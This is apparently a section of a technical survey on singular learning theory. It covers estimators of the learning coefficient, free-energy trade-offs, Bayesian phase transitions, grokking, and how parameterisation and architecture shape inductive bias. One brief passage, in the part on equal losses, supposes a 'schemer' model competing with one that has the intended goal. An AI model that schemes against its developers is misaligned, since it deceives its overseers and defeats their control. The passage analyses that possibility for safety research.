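To test the estimator, Lau and colleagues used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps such as ReLUs in between. These networks can only compute what a single matrix could, but their parameter spaces are highly singular, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived an exact formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated 54 to 100 networks at each of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely followed the formula, both at perfect solutions that the researchers had constructed and at solutions that SGD found.

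The formula gives the smallest λ among all perfect solutions, so it is only a lower bound on the λ of the solution each test used. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by generating solutions whose own λ they could compute. They also compared SGLD with four other samplers. SGLD could give accurate estimates, but mainly at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs broke down, and it consistently underestimated λ at the most singular solutions. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of settings and better at ranking solutions by λ, though they overestimated λ at more typical solutions.

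One of these two samplers, which borrows its scaling from the RMSProp optimiser, makes it obvious when its steps are too large, because its estimates jump far above the theoretical maximum of d/2. SGLD can fail by giving a wrong but plausible number. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses an RMSProp-type sampler on transformer language models.

These tests have limits. Hitchcock and Hoogland could compute λ for typical solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, and deep linear networks may lack some kinds of singularity that ordinary networks have. There is also no proof that the samplers converge. The standard proofs assume that the slope of the loss doesn't grow too quickly far from the solution, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. They describe the samplers' success as unexplained.

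### Bounds for networks with one hidden layer

For networks with nonlinear units, exact learning coefficients are known only in special cases, so upper bounds are useful for checking estimates. Kurumadani (2026) derives one in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* for networks with a single hidden layer and smooth activation functions such as tanh or swish.

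Take a network with one input, ten tanh units and one output, and suppose the right output is always 0. The network computes

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₀ tanh(b₁₀x).

Expanding each tanh as a power series gives a term in x whose coefficient is the sum of aᵢbᵢ, a term in x³ that depends on the sum of aᵢbᵢ³, a term in x⁵ that depends on the sum of aᵢbᵢ⁵, and so on. All of these sums have to be zero, but when the weights are small, the later sums are close to zero anyway, so they constrain the weights less.

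Kurumadani turns this into a shopping problem. Each incoming weight b adds 1 to the budget, each outgoing weight a allows one purchase, and a condition that involves the k-th power of b costs k. The buyer starts with the cheapest conditions and can buy a fraction of the last one. In this example the budget is 10, so the buyer can get the first three conditions for 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and spend the remaining 1 on a seventh of the next, which costs 7. The bound on λ is half the number of purchases, or about 1.57, while d/2 is 10. Doubling the hidden layer to 20 units doubles the parameter count but raises the bound only to 2.22.

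For networks with a single input, the bound matches the exact values of λ that other researchers had found. With two or more inputs, it can be higher than the true value.

### Models with billions of parameters

When exact values aren't available, researchers mostly compare estimates between similar networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. They used the same sampler settings within each set of runs, so the difference between two networks' estimates is easier to trust than either estimate alone.

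By late 2026, according to Ji and colleagues, researchers had applied λ estimates and closely related methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. No one knows the true λ of any of these models.

Ji and colleagues examined what the estimator measures in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, by estimating λ separately for each of its 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks. With standard settings, SGLD moved the weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so its samples weren't local in any useful sense. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only that pull.

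They therefore disturbed the weights by small, controlled amounts that kept the predictions nearly the same. When the disturbance was 2.5% of a typical weight, the average rise in the loss matched that of a quadratic bowl to within 0.04% in the median case. Close to the trained weights, then, the estimate was almost entirely a count of curved directions, which researchers can get from the curvature alone. The count also depended on the threshold for calling a direction curved, because the curvatures covered a continuous range with no gap between steep and flat directions. Over the last hundredfold drop in the threshold that they examined, the count grew roughly 16-fold.

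The estimates can still carry information about what a component does. On a task of closing nested brackets, Ji and colleagues compared each component's λ estimate with the effect of removing that component. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on this task, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### What the exponent leaves out

Two solutions with the same λ can have very different volumes because of the constant c. In a regular model, c is proportional to 1 over the square root of the product of all the curvatures. For example, two solutions in a regular model with 1,000 parameters both have λ = 500, but if one has four times the curvature of the other in every direction, it has about 10³⁰¹ times less volume at every small tolerance.

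The constant can also outweigh a difference in λ. Multiplying the loss a²b² by 10⁸ leaves λ at 1/2 but shrinks the region's area at a tolerance of 0.01 to 0.0005, compared with 0.03 for the disc. The solution with the lower λ has more area only at tolerances below about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Real training data are finite and researchers measure behaviour at finite tolerances, so the solution with the lower λ may not have more volume in practice.

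This is one reason why Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume itself. Their method also gives a rough check on the exponent, since the rate at which volume grows with the tolerance should approach λ when the tolerance is small. For Pythia 31M they found an exponent near half the parameter count, as a regular model would give, and their CIFAR-10 network gave a similar result for tolerances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. Studies of λ find lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this may be because they measured the change in the network's predictions instead of the loss, and because they weighted settings by the initialisation distribution, which limits how much the flat directions contribute.

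Their sampling method may also produce this exponent by itself. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and its loss is the square of one of them, so the true λ is 1/2. Almost every random direction has a small but nonzero component along that parameter, so the distance to the edge of the region is proportional to √ε. The plain estimator raises this distance to the power 1,000 and gives a volume proportional to ε⁵⁰⁰, as if the loss depended on all 1,000 parameters. As with the ellipsoid, the directions that would correct the estimate are too rare to appear in a random sample.

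## Free energy: how fit and complexity are traded

The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks, but not how well the solution fits. A network that gives the same answer to every input can have a low λ and a high loss. To compare solutions that differ in both respects, singular learning theory uses the free energy, the sum of a penalty for poor fit and a penalty for complexity.

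### Fit and volume in one number

Take a region U of parameter space, such as a small ball around one solution. Each setting w in the region has a prior density φ(w) and an average loss Lₙ(w) on n training examples. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right output, so the probability of all n outputs together is e^(−nLₙ(w)). The free energy of the region is

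Fₙ(U) = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U.

The integral is the region's posterior weight before normalisation. If one region's free energy is 1 lower than another's, its posterior probability is e (about 2.72) times as large.

Watanabe proved that when n is large,

Fₙ(U) = nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where w\* is the best solution in the region, and λ and m are its learning coefficient and multiplicity.

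The first term is the loss of the best solution, added up over all the examples. The next two come from volume. A setting whose average loss is much more than 1/n above the best adds little to the integral, because e^(−n × excess loss) is then close to zero. The settings that count have a volume of about c(1/n)^λ (log n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of this is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log c.

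The log log n term is small, lowering the free energy by only 2.6 at a million examples with m = 2. The remainder contains log c, the prior density near the solution, and random variation from the sample. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, so each parameter adds ½ log n to the free energy.

The theorem requires the loss to be smooth in a strong sense and to vary only a limited amount between examples. The version in Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) also requires the network to be able to represent the true data distribution exactly. Under these conditions, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data, measured as a KL divergence, is about λ/n. With λ = 100 and n = 10,000 examples, that is 0.01 nats. This is the error for predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas training produces a single network.

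### When a better fit is worth its complexity

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 100. If we ignore the smaller terms, their free energies are 0.10n + 10 log n and 0.09n + 100 log n.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,821 |
| 104,000 | 10,516 | 10,515 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,138 | 91,382 |

B's loss is 0.01 lower per example, but its complexity term is larger by 90 log n, which grows much more slowly than n. A has the lower free energy until about 104,000 examples, after which B does.

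The switch is abrupt. Near the crossing point, each additional thousand examples multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 9,000, so the posterior goes from 99% A to 99% B while the dataset grows by only about 1%. Such a switch is called a Bayesian phase transition, and the number of examples at which it happens is the critical sample size.

The neglected constants can move the crossing but can't prevent it, because B's advantage in fit eventually exceeds any fixed amount. If B's λ of 100 comes from 200 curved directions, making each one 2.72 times flatter lowers B's free energy by 100, and the crossing then comes at about 93,000 examples.

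### When the losses are equal

If two solutions have the same loss, the first terms cancel. The posterior odds of the more complex solution then scale as

n^(−Δλ),

where Δλ is the difference between the learning coefficients. If Δλ is 2, a million examples give a factor of 10⁻¹².

This result is fragile in two ways. First, the losses have to be almost exactly equal. At a million examples the complexity penalty is only 2 log n, or about 28, so a loss advantage of 0.00003 per example would cancel it. Second, the constants matter much more than in the previous case, because the term they compete with grows only as log n. In an earlier example, the constants made the volumes of two regular solutions differ by a factor of 10³⁰¹. If they favored the solution with the higher λ by that much, a Δλ of 2 would overcome them only at about n = 10¹⁵⁰. When the losses are equal, then, λ alone predicts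 the posterior odds only if the constants are similar or n is enormous.

If a schemer and a model with the intended goal fit equally well, the formula could convert a known difference in their λ into odds, but it doesn't show which has the lower λ. Levine notes more generally that the theory doesn't imply that the selected solution does what its developers intended. It could equally be a shortcut that works only on the training distribution.

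### The same trade in bits

Free energy is also a description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves this by constructing a two-part code. The sender first specifies a distribution that the network can compute, then sends the data encoded with that distribution.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that everything the network can compute is within a tolerance ε of something on the list.
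2. Each distribution on the list gets a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space within ε of it. For a distribution close to the true one, this is about λ log(1/ε).
3. The sender names the distribution closest to the best fit. Because it is slightly off, encoding n examples with it costs up to about nε more than necessary.

A finer list makes the data cheaper to send and the distribution more expensive to name. The total, nε + λ log(1/ε), is smallest at ε = λ/n, so the sender should specify the parameters more precisely as the data accumulate. With a tolerance proportional to 1/n, the whole message exceeds the ideal length by

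λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded remainder. These are the complexity terms of the free energy. At the crossing between A and B, stating B takes about 1,500 bits more than stating A, and B's better predictions save about 1,500 bits on the data.

The proof assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly. Language doesn't meet these assumptions, so the paper also tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It measured how far one could compress each model, for example by storing the weights at lower precision, before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates of λ were harder to compress, and for lower-precision storage the relationship was close to linear over much of training. The paper treats this as an independent check on the estimates, but both measurements involve disturbing the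 weights, since the estimator adds noise to them and lower-precision storage rounds them.

Troiani and Murfet connect free energy to program length. If M is the Solomonoff distribution, which weights data by the programs that output them, their construction gives

−log M(data) ≤ nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

The remainder includes the description of the architecture and the prior, whose length does not depend on the number of examples. Because this is only an upper bound, a much shorter program may describe the same data.

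### Pentagons and hexagons

The expansion holds in the limit of many examples, so its predictions need to be tested at realistic sample sizes. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough to calculate λ exactly. The network has 18 parameters and is trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct all six. Only one of the six is nonzero in any input.

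The weights assign each of the six inputs an arrow in a plane, and in the solutions compared here the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three parameters, and each adds ½ to λ, which accounts for the difference of 1.5.

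The hexagon also has larger weights, which are less likely under the bell-curve prior. Chen and colleagues estimated that this adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. The two free energies are equal when

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.75 = 0,

which gives n = 601. Without the contribution from the prior, the answer would be about 445, so at these sample sizes the constants matter a good deal.

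The researchers then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each sample size. Hexagons replaced pentagons as the most common solution between 600 and 700 examples. This agrees well with the formula, given that it neglects other small terms. Below 400 examples, however, the researchers could not classify the samples reliably.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a high-loss arrangement of four arrows, which made transitions easier to see. The loss fell in steps, with flat stretches at the values they had calculated for known polygons. The estimated λ rose at each drop, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". Some λ estimates were negative, which a true λ cannot be, so they relied only on the order of the estimates.

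None of the SGD transitions went from pentagon to hexagon, even though the formula favours the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1 with 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that this transition may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. The posterior can shift its weight between distant regions as data arrive, whereas SGD has to travel between them and may meet a barrier of high loss.

They therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also has a transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. The converse need not hold. Their free energy curves supported the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw in training, and were inconclusive for those two.

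### A general solution that training later abandons

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the same trade-off in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* to explain why a transformer can learn a general method and then lose it. Their transformer, which had 2.65 million parameters, read sequences of up to 16 examples and predicted each example's output y from the examples before it. Each y was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. The eight weights, called a task, stayed the same within a sequence, and during training they came from a fixed list of M tasks.

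One solution is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the examples and works for any task. The other is to memorise the list of tasks and work out which one the sequence comes from. Memorising gives a lower training loss but fails on new tasks.

With very few tasks on the list, the transformers went straight to memorising them. With 362 or more, they learned ridge regression and kept using it. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the transformers specialised.

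Carroll and colleagues explain this by the crossover from a simple solution to a better-fitting one. Adding tasks makes the memorising solution more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. With few tasks, memorising has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so there is no trade-off. With more tasks, ridge regression has the lower λ, and so the lower free energy, until there are enough data for memorising's lower loss to outweigh its higher λ. They treat further training steps as if they were further examples, which Watanabe's theorem does not justify.

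To test this, they estimated λ for the fully trained transformers. Among those that memorised, λ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at around the list length where the detour first appeared. But above 32 tasks, the estimates unexpectedly stopped rising. The researchers suspect these transformers had learned only an incomplete version of the memorising solution.

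The transformers trained on 362 or more tasks are harder to reconcile with the theory. Memorising any finite list of tasks gives a lower loss than ridge regression, so it should always eventually replace ridge regression, but in these runs it never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have had too little capacity or training, or may have lost the ability to change late in training. They also allow that SGD may differ from Bayesian learning here, and they leave the question open.

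### Grokking with a fixed dataset

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, happens while the number of examples, n, stays the same, so a phase transition in n can't explain the delay. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore uses λ only to compare the solutions, and treats the timing of the switch between them as a matter of training dynamics.

The paper trained networks to add numbers modulo 53, using one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. Averaged over 100 random starts, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed during this time. We would expect this if the network moved from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one with nearly the same loss. The estimate used only training data, so the test examples could not have affected it.

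The paper also derives formulas for λ, but they don't confirm this ranking. For these networks, they give at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for the general solution. The two figures are not directly comparable. The memorising formula treats the hidden units' incoming weights as frozen, so it leaves out whatever those weights would add. The general-solution formula assumes that all 1,024 units do different things and, according to the paper, gives too high a value if they don't. That value would fall below 27,000 if the network effectively used fewer than about 340 units. In the experiments, the final λ did grow in proportion to the number of units, as the general-solution formula predicts.

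A falling λ is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that the estimated volume shrank during grokking, because volume also depends on the constant c, which is smaller when curvature is higher. Late in the runs on addition modulo 53, after accuracy levelled off, λ kept falling while the total curvature of the loss rose.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy could also predict the timing of transitions. The idea came from chemistry, where the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on its energy barrier. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The change in free energy between memorising and generalising was only weakly related to the logarithm of the delay, and the paper's sign conventions leave it unclear whether the direction supports the hypothesis.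 In a second experiment, on the polygon network, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected transitions. Neither experiment measured the barrier between solutions, and its height can't be inferred from the difference in their free energy.

### Opposing staircases

Watanabe's theorem describes the posterior as the number of examples grows, but a training run usually has a limited dataset and follows a single path through parameter space. Noise makes SGD behave somewhat like a posterior sampler, and Levine notes that one can derive SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. The direct comparisons of trained networks with random sampling showed that this resemblance has limits. Nobody has proved that SGD trades loss against λ the way the posterior does.

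Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, for which researchers can solve both sides exactly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two matrices, and the target matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. If the initial weights are small and suitably aligned, the network learns each stretch separately. The learned strength a of a stretch with target s follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

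in suitable units of time. It stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, and levels off at s. If both strengths start at one millionth, the larger is half learned at t = 2.5 and the smaller at t = 6.9. The squared error therefore drops from 10 to 1, stays there for a time, and then drops to 0.

The flat stretch lies near a saddle point, where the loss has no slope but still falls in some directions. This is a problem for the theory, because λ is defined only at a minimum. Near a saddle such as x² − y², a range of settings has a lower loss than the saddle. The volume of settings with a loss no more than ε above the saddle's therefore doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so it has no exponent to measure.

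The opposing-staircases problem requires a replacement for λ at saddles. One of Levine's suggestions is to count only nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For x² − y², the area of these settings shrinks roughly as ε log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. The next step is to calculate this exponent at every saddle of a deep linear network, then prove or disprove that it rises each time the loss drops, as the estimated λ did in the polygon network.

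A proof would show that gradient descent goes from simple solutions to complex ones in at least one kind of network. To close the gap for ordinary networks, the result would also have to extend to nonlinear networks and predict how long training stays at each solution, including cases like the pentagon, where training stays at one solution even though the posterior has shifted to another. It would also have to cover grokking, in which λ falls while the training loss hardly changes.

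## How the count changes with the parameterisation

A solution's volume depends on the parameter space, which the network's designer chooses. Expressing the same functions with different parameters changes their volumes, sometimes enough to reverse which of two solutions is larger.

### One weight, two answers

Suppose a model has a single weight w, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It behaves in way A when w is below 0.1 and in way B otherwise, so A has 10% of the volume. If we instead parameterise the model by u, where w = u⁴, and draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, the model can still compute exactly the same functions. But w is now below 0.1 whenever u is below 0.56 (the fourth root of 0.1), so A has 56% of the volume.

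The share changes because equal stretches of u don't correspond to equal stretches of w. The lower half of u's range gives values of w below 0.0625. If we drew u from the distribution that makes w uniform, A's share would return to 10%. But developers usually draw parameters from a standard distribution, whichever parameters they use, so the choice of parameters changes the odds. The principle of indifference gives both answers, depending on whether we apply it to w or to u.

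Stacking layers has a similar effect, because a signal that passes through several layers is multiplied by a weight in each. If the weights are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that their product is below 0.1 is 10% for one layer, 33% for two, 60% for three and 80% for four.

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input by its own chain of weights and adds up the results. The product of the weights in a chain is that input's effective weight. With 100 inputs and the uniform weights above, about 10 effective weights start below 0.1 in a one-layer network, and about 80 do in a four-layer network. Deeper random networks of this kind are therefore sparser, meaning that fewer inputs have much influence.

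Gradient descent adds to this preference. When w = u⁴, a step along u changes w at a rate proportional to w^(3/2), so small effective weights barely move while larger ones grow quickly. Take a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and a target output of 2. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it. If both effective weights start at one millionth and the steps are very small, training ends here:

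| Parameterisation | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w itself | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| w = u² | 0.9995 | 0.001 |
| w = u⁴ | 1.0000 | 0.000004 |

All three solutions fit perfectly, but the deeper networks almost ignore the second input. This is an instance of a standard result about networks trained from near zero. A one-layer linear network finds the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, while a diagonal network with two or more layers approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute effective weights, which tends to be sparse.

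### Sharp and flat versions of one function

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, and sharp otherwise. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argued against explaining good generalisation by flatness, because one can make a ReLU network's minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

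For positive inputs, a single ReLU with positive incoming weight a and positive outgoing weight b behaves like the earlier toy model, with the loss (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) give the same output for every input. The total curvature of the loss at a solution is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at the first setting and about 2 million at the second.

Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling undermines three common measures of flatness:

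- **The volume of the connected low-loss region.** This is infinite for every minimum in a network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Start with a small box of low-loss settings and rescale it. If one layer has more weights than the other, the box can grow without limit. If they have equally many, the box keeps its size, but one can make infinitely many copies that don't overlap.
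- **The curvature.** Rescaling can make the largest curvature exceed any chosen value. In a deep network it can do this in many directions at once, so counting the steep directions doesn't avoid the problem.
- **The highest loss within a fixed distance.** Shrink the first layer until its weights are closer to zero than that distance. The neighbourhood then includes a network with a constant output, which usually has a high loss.

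Other parameterisations allow even more freedom. The common technique of weight normalisation writes a set of weights as a length multiplied by a direction, and stores the direction as a vector whose length doesn't affect the function. The minimum looks flatter as that vector gets longer. Measuring how strongly the function responds to its inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result depends on the scale of the inputs.

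The argument proves that sharp versions of good solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that among the minima standard training finds, the flatter ones tend to generalise better. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) found exceptions to this relationship in two-layer ReLU networks, even without deliberate rescaling. Depending on the data and the architecture, flatness provably implied good generalisation in some settings, while in others some of the flattest solutions generalised badly. In the latter settings, algorithms that search for flat minima sometimes failed to generalise and sometimes generalised well anyway.

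### Using the initialisation distribution

One reply to the rescaling argument is to measure volume by probability under the initialisation distribution, as Scherlis and Belrose do. If a and b are each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the probability that both are positive and their product is within 0.01 of 1 is about 0.13%. Rescaled copies with extreme weights add almost nothing to this probability, because the distribution makes such weights very unlikely. Its density at (10, 0.1) is about 2 × 10²¹ times lower than at (1, 1).

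This gives a definite volume to each function but not to each local region. The local volume around (10, 0.1) is far smaller than the one around (1, 1), although the two networks behave identically. A small local volume can therefore result from badly scaled weights rather than from a complex function.

The reply also accepts that volume depends on the network's design. In the opening example, 10% is the right figure for the model that draws w and 56% for the model that draws u.

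Natural gradient descent could reduce this dependence on the parameterisation, because it measures each step by how much the function changes rather than how far the parameters move. With tiny steps, its path doesn't depend on how one writes the parameters. Scherlis and Belrose predict that it would generalise badly, for the same reason they give for Adam and Adagrad.

### What the learning coefficient keeps

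The other reply is to use the learning coefficient λ. Lau and colleagues proved that λ doesn't change under a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near a solution, such a change stretches or shrinks small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive limits, so it affects the constant in front of the volume formula but not the exponent λ. For example, if w = 3u, the loss w² becomes 9u², and the range of u that keeps the loss within ε is a third as wide but still proportional to √ε.

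ReLU rescaling is a change of this kind, so (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) have the same λ. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tested whether practical estimates of λ also stay the same under rescaling. They did, up to statistical error, across rescalings spanning eight orders of magnitude, provided the sampler used suitable preconditioning.

The map w = u⁴ is smooth, but its inverse isn't smooth at zero, where the fourth root has infinite slope. Suppose the loss is w², so the solution is at w = 0. The settings with loss below ε have w below ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. In terms of u, the loss is u⁸, so the settings have u below ε^(1/8) and λ = 1/8.

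A solution at w = 0.5 keeps its λ of 1/2, because the map and its inverse are both smooth there. The two solutions therefore have equal learning coefficients in w but different ones in u. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solution at 0.5 takes up 0.2% of the range of w, twice as much as the solution at zero. In the range of u, the solution at zero takes up 18% and the solution at w = 0.5 takes up 0.08%. The difference in λ reflects the same preference for small effective weights.

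The change from 1/2 to 1/8 has the same cause as the change from 10% to 56%. If we express the uniform distribution of w in terms of u, the volume element is 4u³ du, and Watanabe's ratio, (h + 1)/(2k), is still (3 + 1)/8 = 1/2. It becomes 1/8 only if we make the distribution uniform in u instead. So relabelling the parameters of a given network doesn't change λ, but building a new network in which u is the natural parameter can change it.

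### Changing the bias by changing the architecture

To test how much such design choices matter in ordinary networks, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. They measured how rapidly the output varies across the inputs, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well its values compress, and found that the three measures agreed closely.

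The activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, strongly affected the complexity of the functions that random networks computed. Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, at any depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. For tanh, this matches the chaotic regime described earlier. The effect of depth therefore varies with the type of network. Depth makes diagonal linear networks sparser, barely affects ReLU networks, and makes tanh networks more complex.

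Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised complexity. Width made no difference. Untrained versions of the language model GPT-2 followed a similar pattern. Their text was more repetitive with ReLUs than with the standard activation, and less repetitive with tanh or sine units.

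The researchers also built a network with no preference for slowly varying functions over fast ones. It adds up waves of every frequency, and with random weights its output looks like white noise. It could be trained like any other network but was practically useless. Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check method stopped generalising with this architecture. The method's success therefore depends on which functions the architecture makes common, not only on finding settings with low loss.

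These biases also affected training. In one task, the network had to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers left a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. ReLU networks generalised for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the answer changes more rapidly, they could fit the training data but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a factor that multiplies the input to each activation. The best factor was larger for the harder versions.

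In another task, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both predicted the label in training. Teney and colleagues then tested the networks on images where only one of the two predicted the label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour. As the factor increased, accuracy based on the digit rose, peaked at an intermediate value of the factor, and then fell. The training data were the same throughout, so the architecture determined which of the two solutions the network learned, though both fit the data.

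One experiment suggests that the architecture shapes both the random network and the trained one. A trained network could instead be complex simply because it started complex, but training a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function didn't lead to a complex solution.

### Fitting the architecture to the task

If the architecture sets the bias, one can look for the best bias for a given task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the activation function with an adjustable curve of about 50 points. It repeatedly trained a network from new random weights and adjusted the curve to improve the network's results on held-out data.

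Learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLUs for classifying images. A search that started from a ReLU ended close to the GELU, which was already widely used. When networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number, learned activations clearly helped, and the better networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between these datasets. On images of house numbers, networks of equal complexity sometimes had different accuracies, so complexity is only one part of the bias.

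In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues applied a similar search to transformers, adjusting the activations and the nonlinear step in attention. The new designs learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. The benefits mostly disappeared on other algorithmic tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than the standard one. The gains were smaller on natural language and computer code, but they transferred better between datasets.

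The type of network also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of fully connected layers, on parity tasks. In these tasks, the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Adding bits makes the rule harder to find, and flipping some labels at random makes it less reliable.

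Transformers did better than MLPs with wrong labels but worse with long inputs. The MLPs reliably learned rules with up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. With training fixed at 10,000 steps, the transformers did best with 8,000 examples, and they failed on rules with more than 10 bits when they were continually given new examples. Most of that failure came from slow training. On 18-bit rules with 80,000 examples, a transformer did no better than chance after 10,000 steps but reached perfect test accuracy after 100,000.

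The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and were trained with a different learning rate and more regularisation. But it shows that a function's volume doesn't always predict how easy it is to learn. De Palma and colleagues' result implies that wide random ReLU networks almost never compute full parity, yet Paren's MLPs learned 16-bit rules, each based on eight of the bits, from about an eighth of all possible inputs.

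### The choice of programming language

Description length also has these problems, even though it doesn't involve parameters. A description has to be in some language, and the choice of language plays the same role as the choice of parameters.

The earlier circuit count shows this on a small scale. With AND and OR gates, OR needs one gate and XOR needs three. With AND and XOR gates instead, XOR needs one gate and OR needs two. If the weight falls by a factor of 2.72 per gate, OR is about 7 times as probable as XOR with the first set of gates, but XOR is about 2.7 times as probable as OR with the second.

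Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language in the same way. The invariance theorem limits the difference. If someone writes an interpreter for language V in language U, any V program also runs in U with the interpreter in front of it. So

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on x. The same holds in the other direction, with another constant.

The constant hardly matters for very long strings. Sterkenburg points out that for two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows. But if one picks the sequence first and the machines afterwards, the sequence's two complexities can differ by any amount, because a language can include any chosen string as a one-symbol command.

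A difference of only 20 bits between two solutions gives odds of about a million to one. If the constant in the invariance theorem is 1,000 bits, the theorem allows a change of language to replace that difference with a much larger one in the opposite direction.

Sterkenburg argues that any case for choosing one language over the others, such as that it seems more natural, looks much like a case for a particular inductive bias. Any computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so each one favours simplicity by its own measure. He therefore doubts that Mingard and colleagues' results link networks to a universal form of simplicity. The results show that networks favour functions that a particular type of compression algorithm compresses well, but it remains an open question which kinds of data suit that bias.

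### Which claims about "more" solutions are definite

A few comparisons hold under any measure. If every setting that produces behaviour B also produces behaviour A, then A has at least as much volume as B. A solution that requires some weight to be exactly zero has no volume under any distribution with a density. Neither rule determines which of two mutually exclusive solutions has more volume when both have some, as OR and XOR do.

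Counts of finite sets, such as the neuron's 25 fitting settings, are also definite, but turning a count into a probability requires a weight for each item.

Once the architecture and the initialisation distribution are fixed, a random initialisation has a definite probability of producing a given behaviour, even if nobody can calculate it. The network and the data distribution determine which of two solutions has the lower λ, and the answer is the same for every smooth initialisation density that is positive near both solutions.

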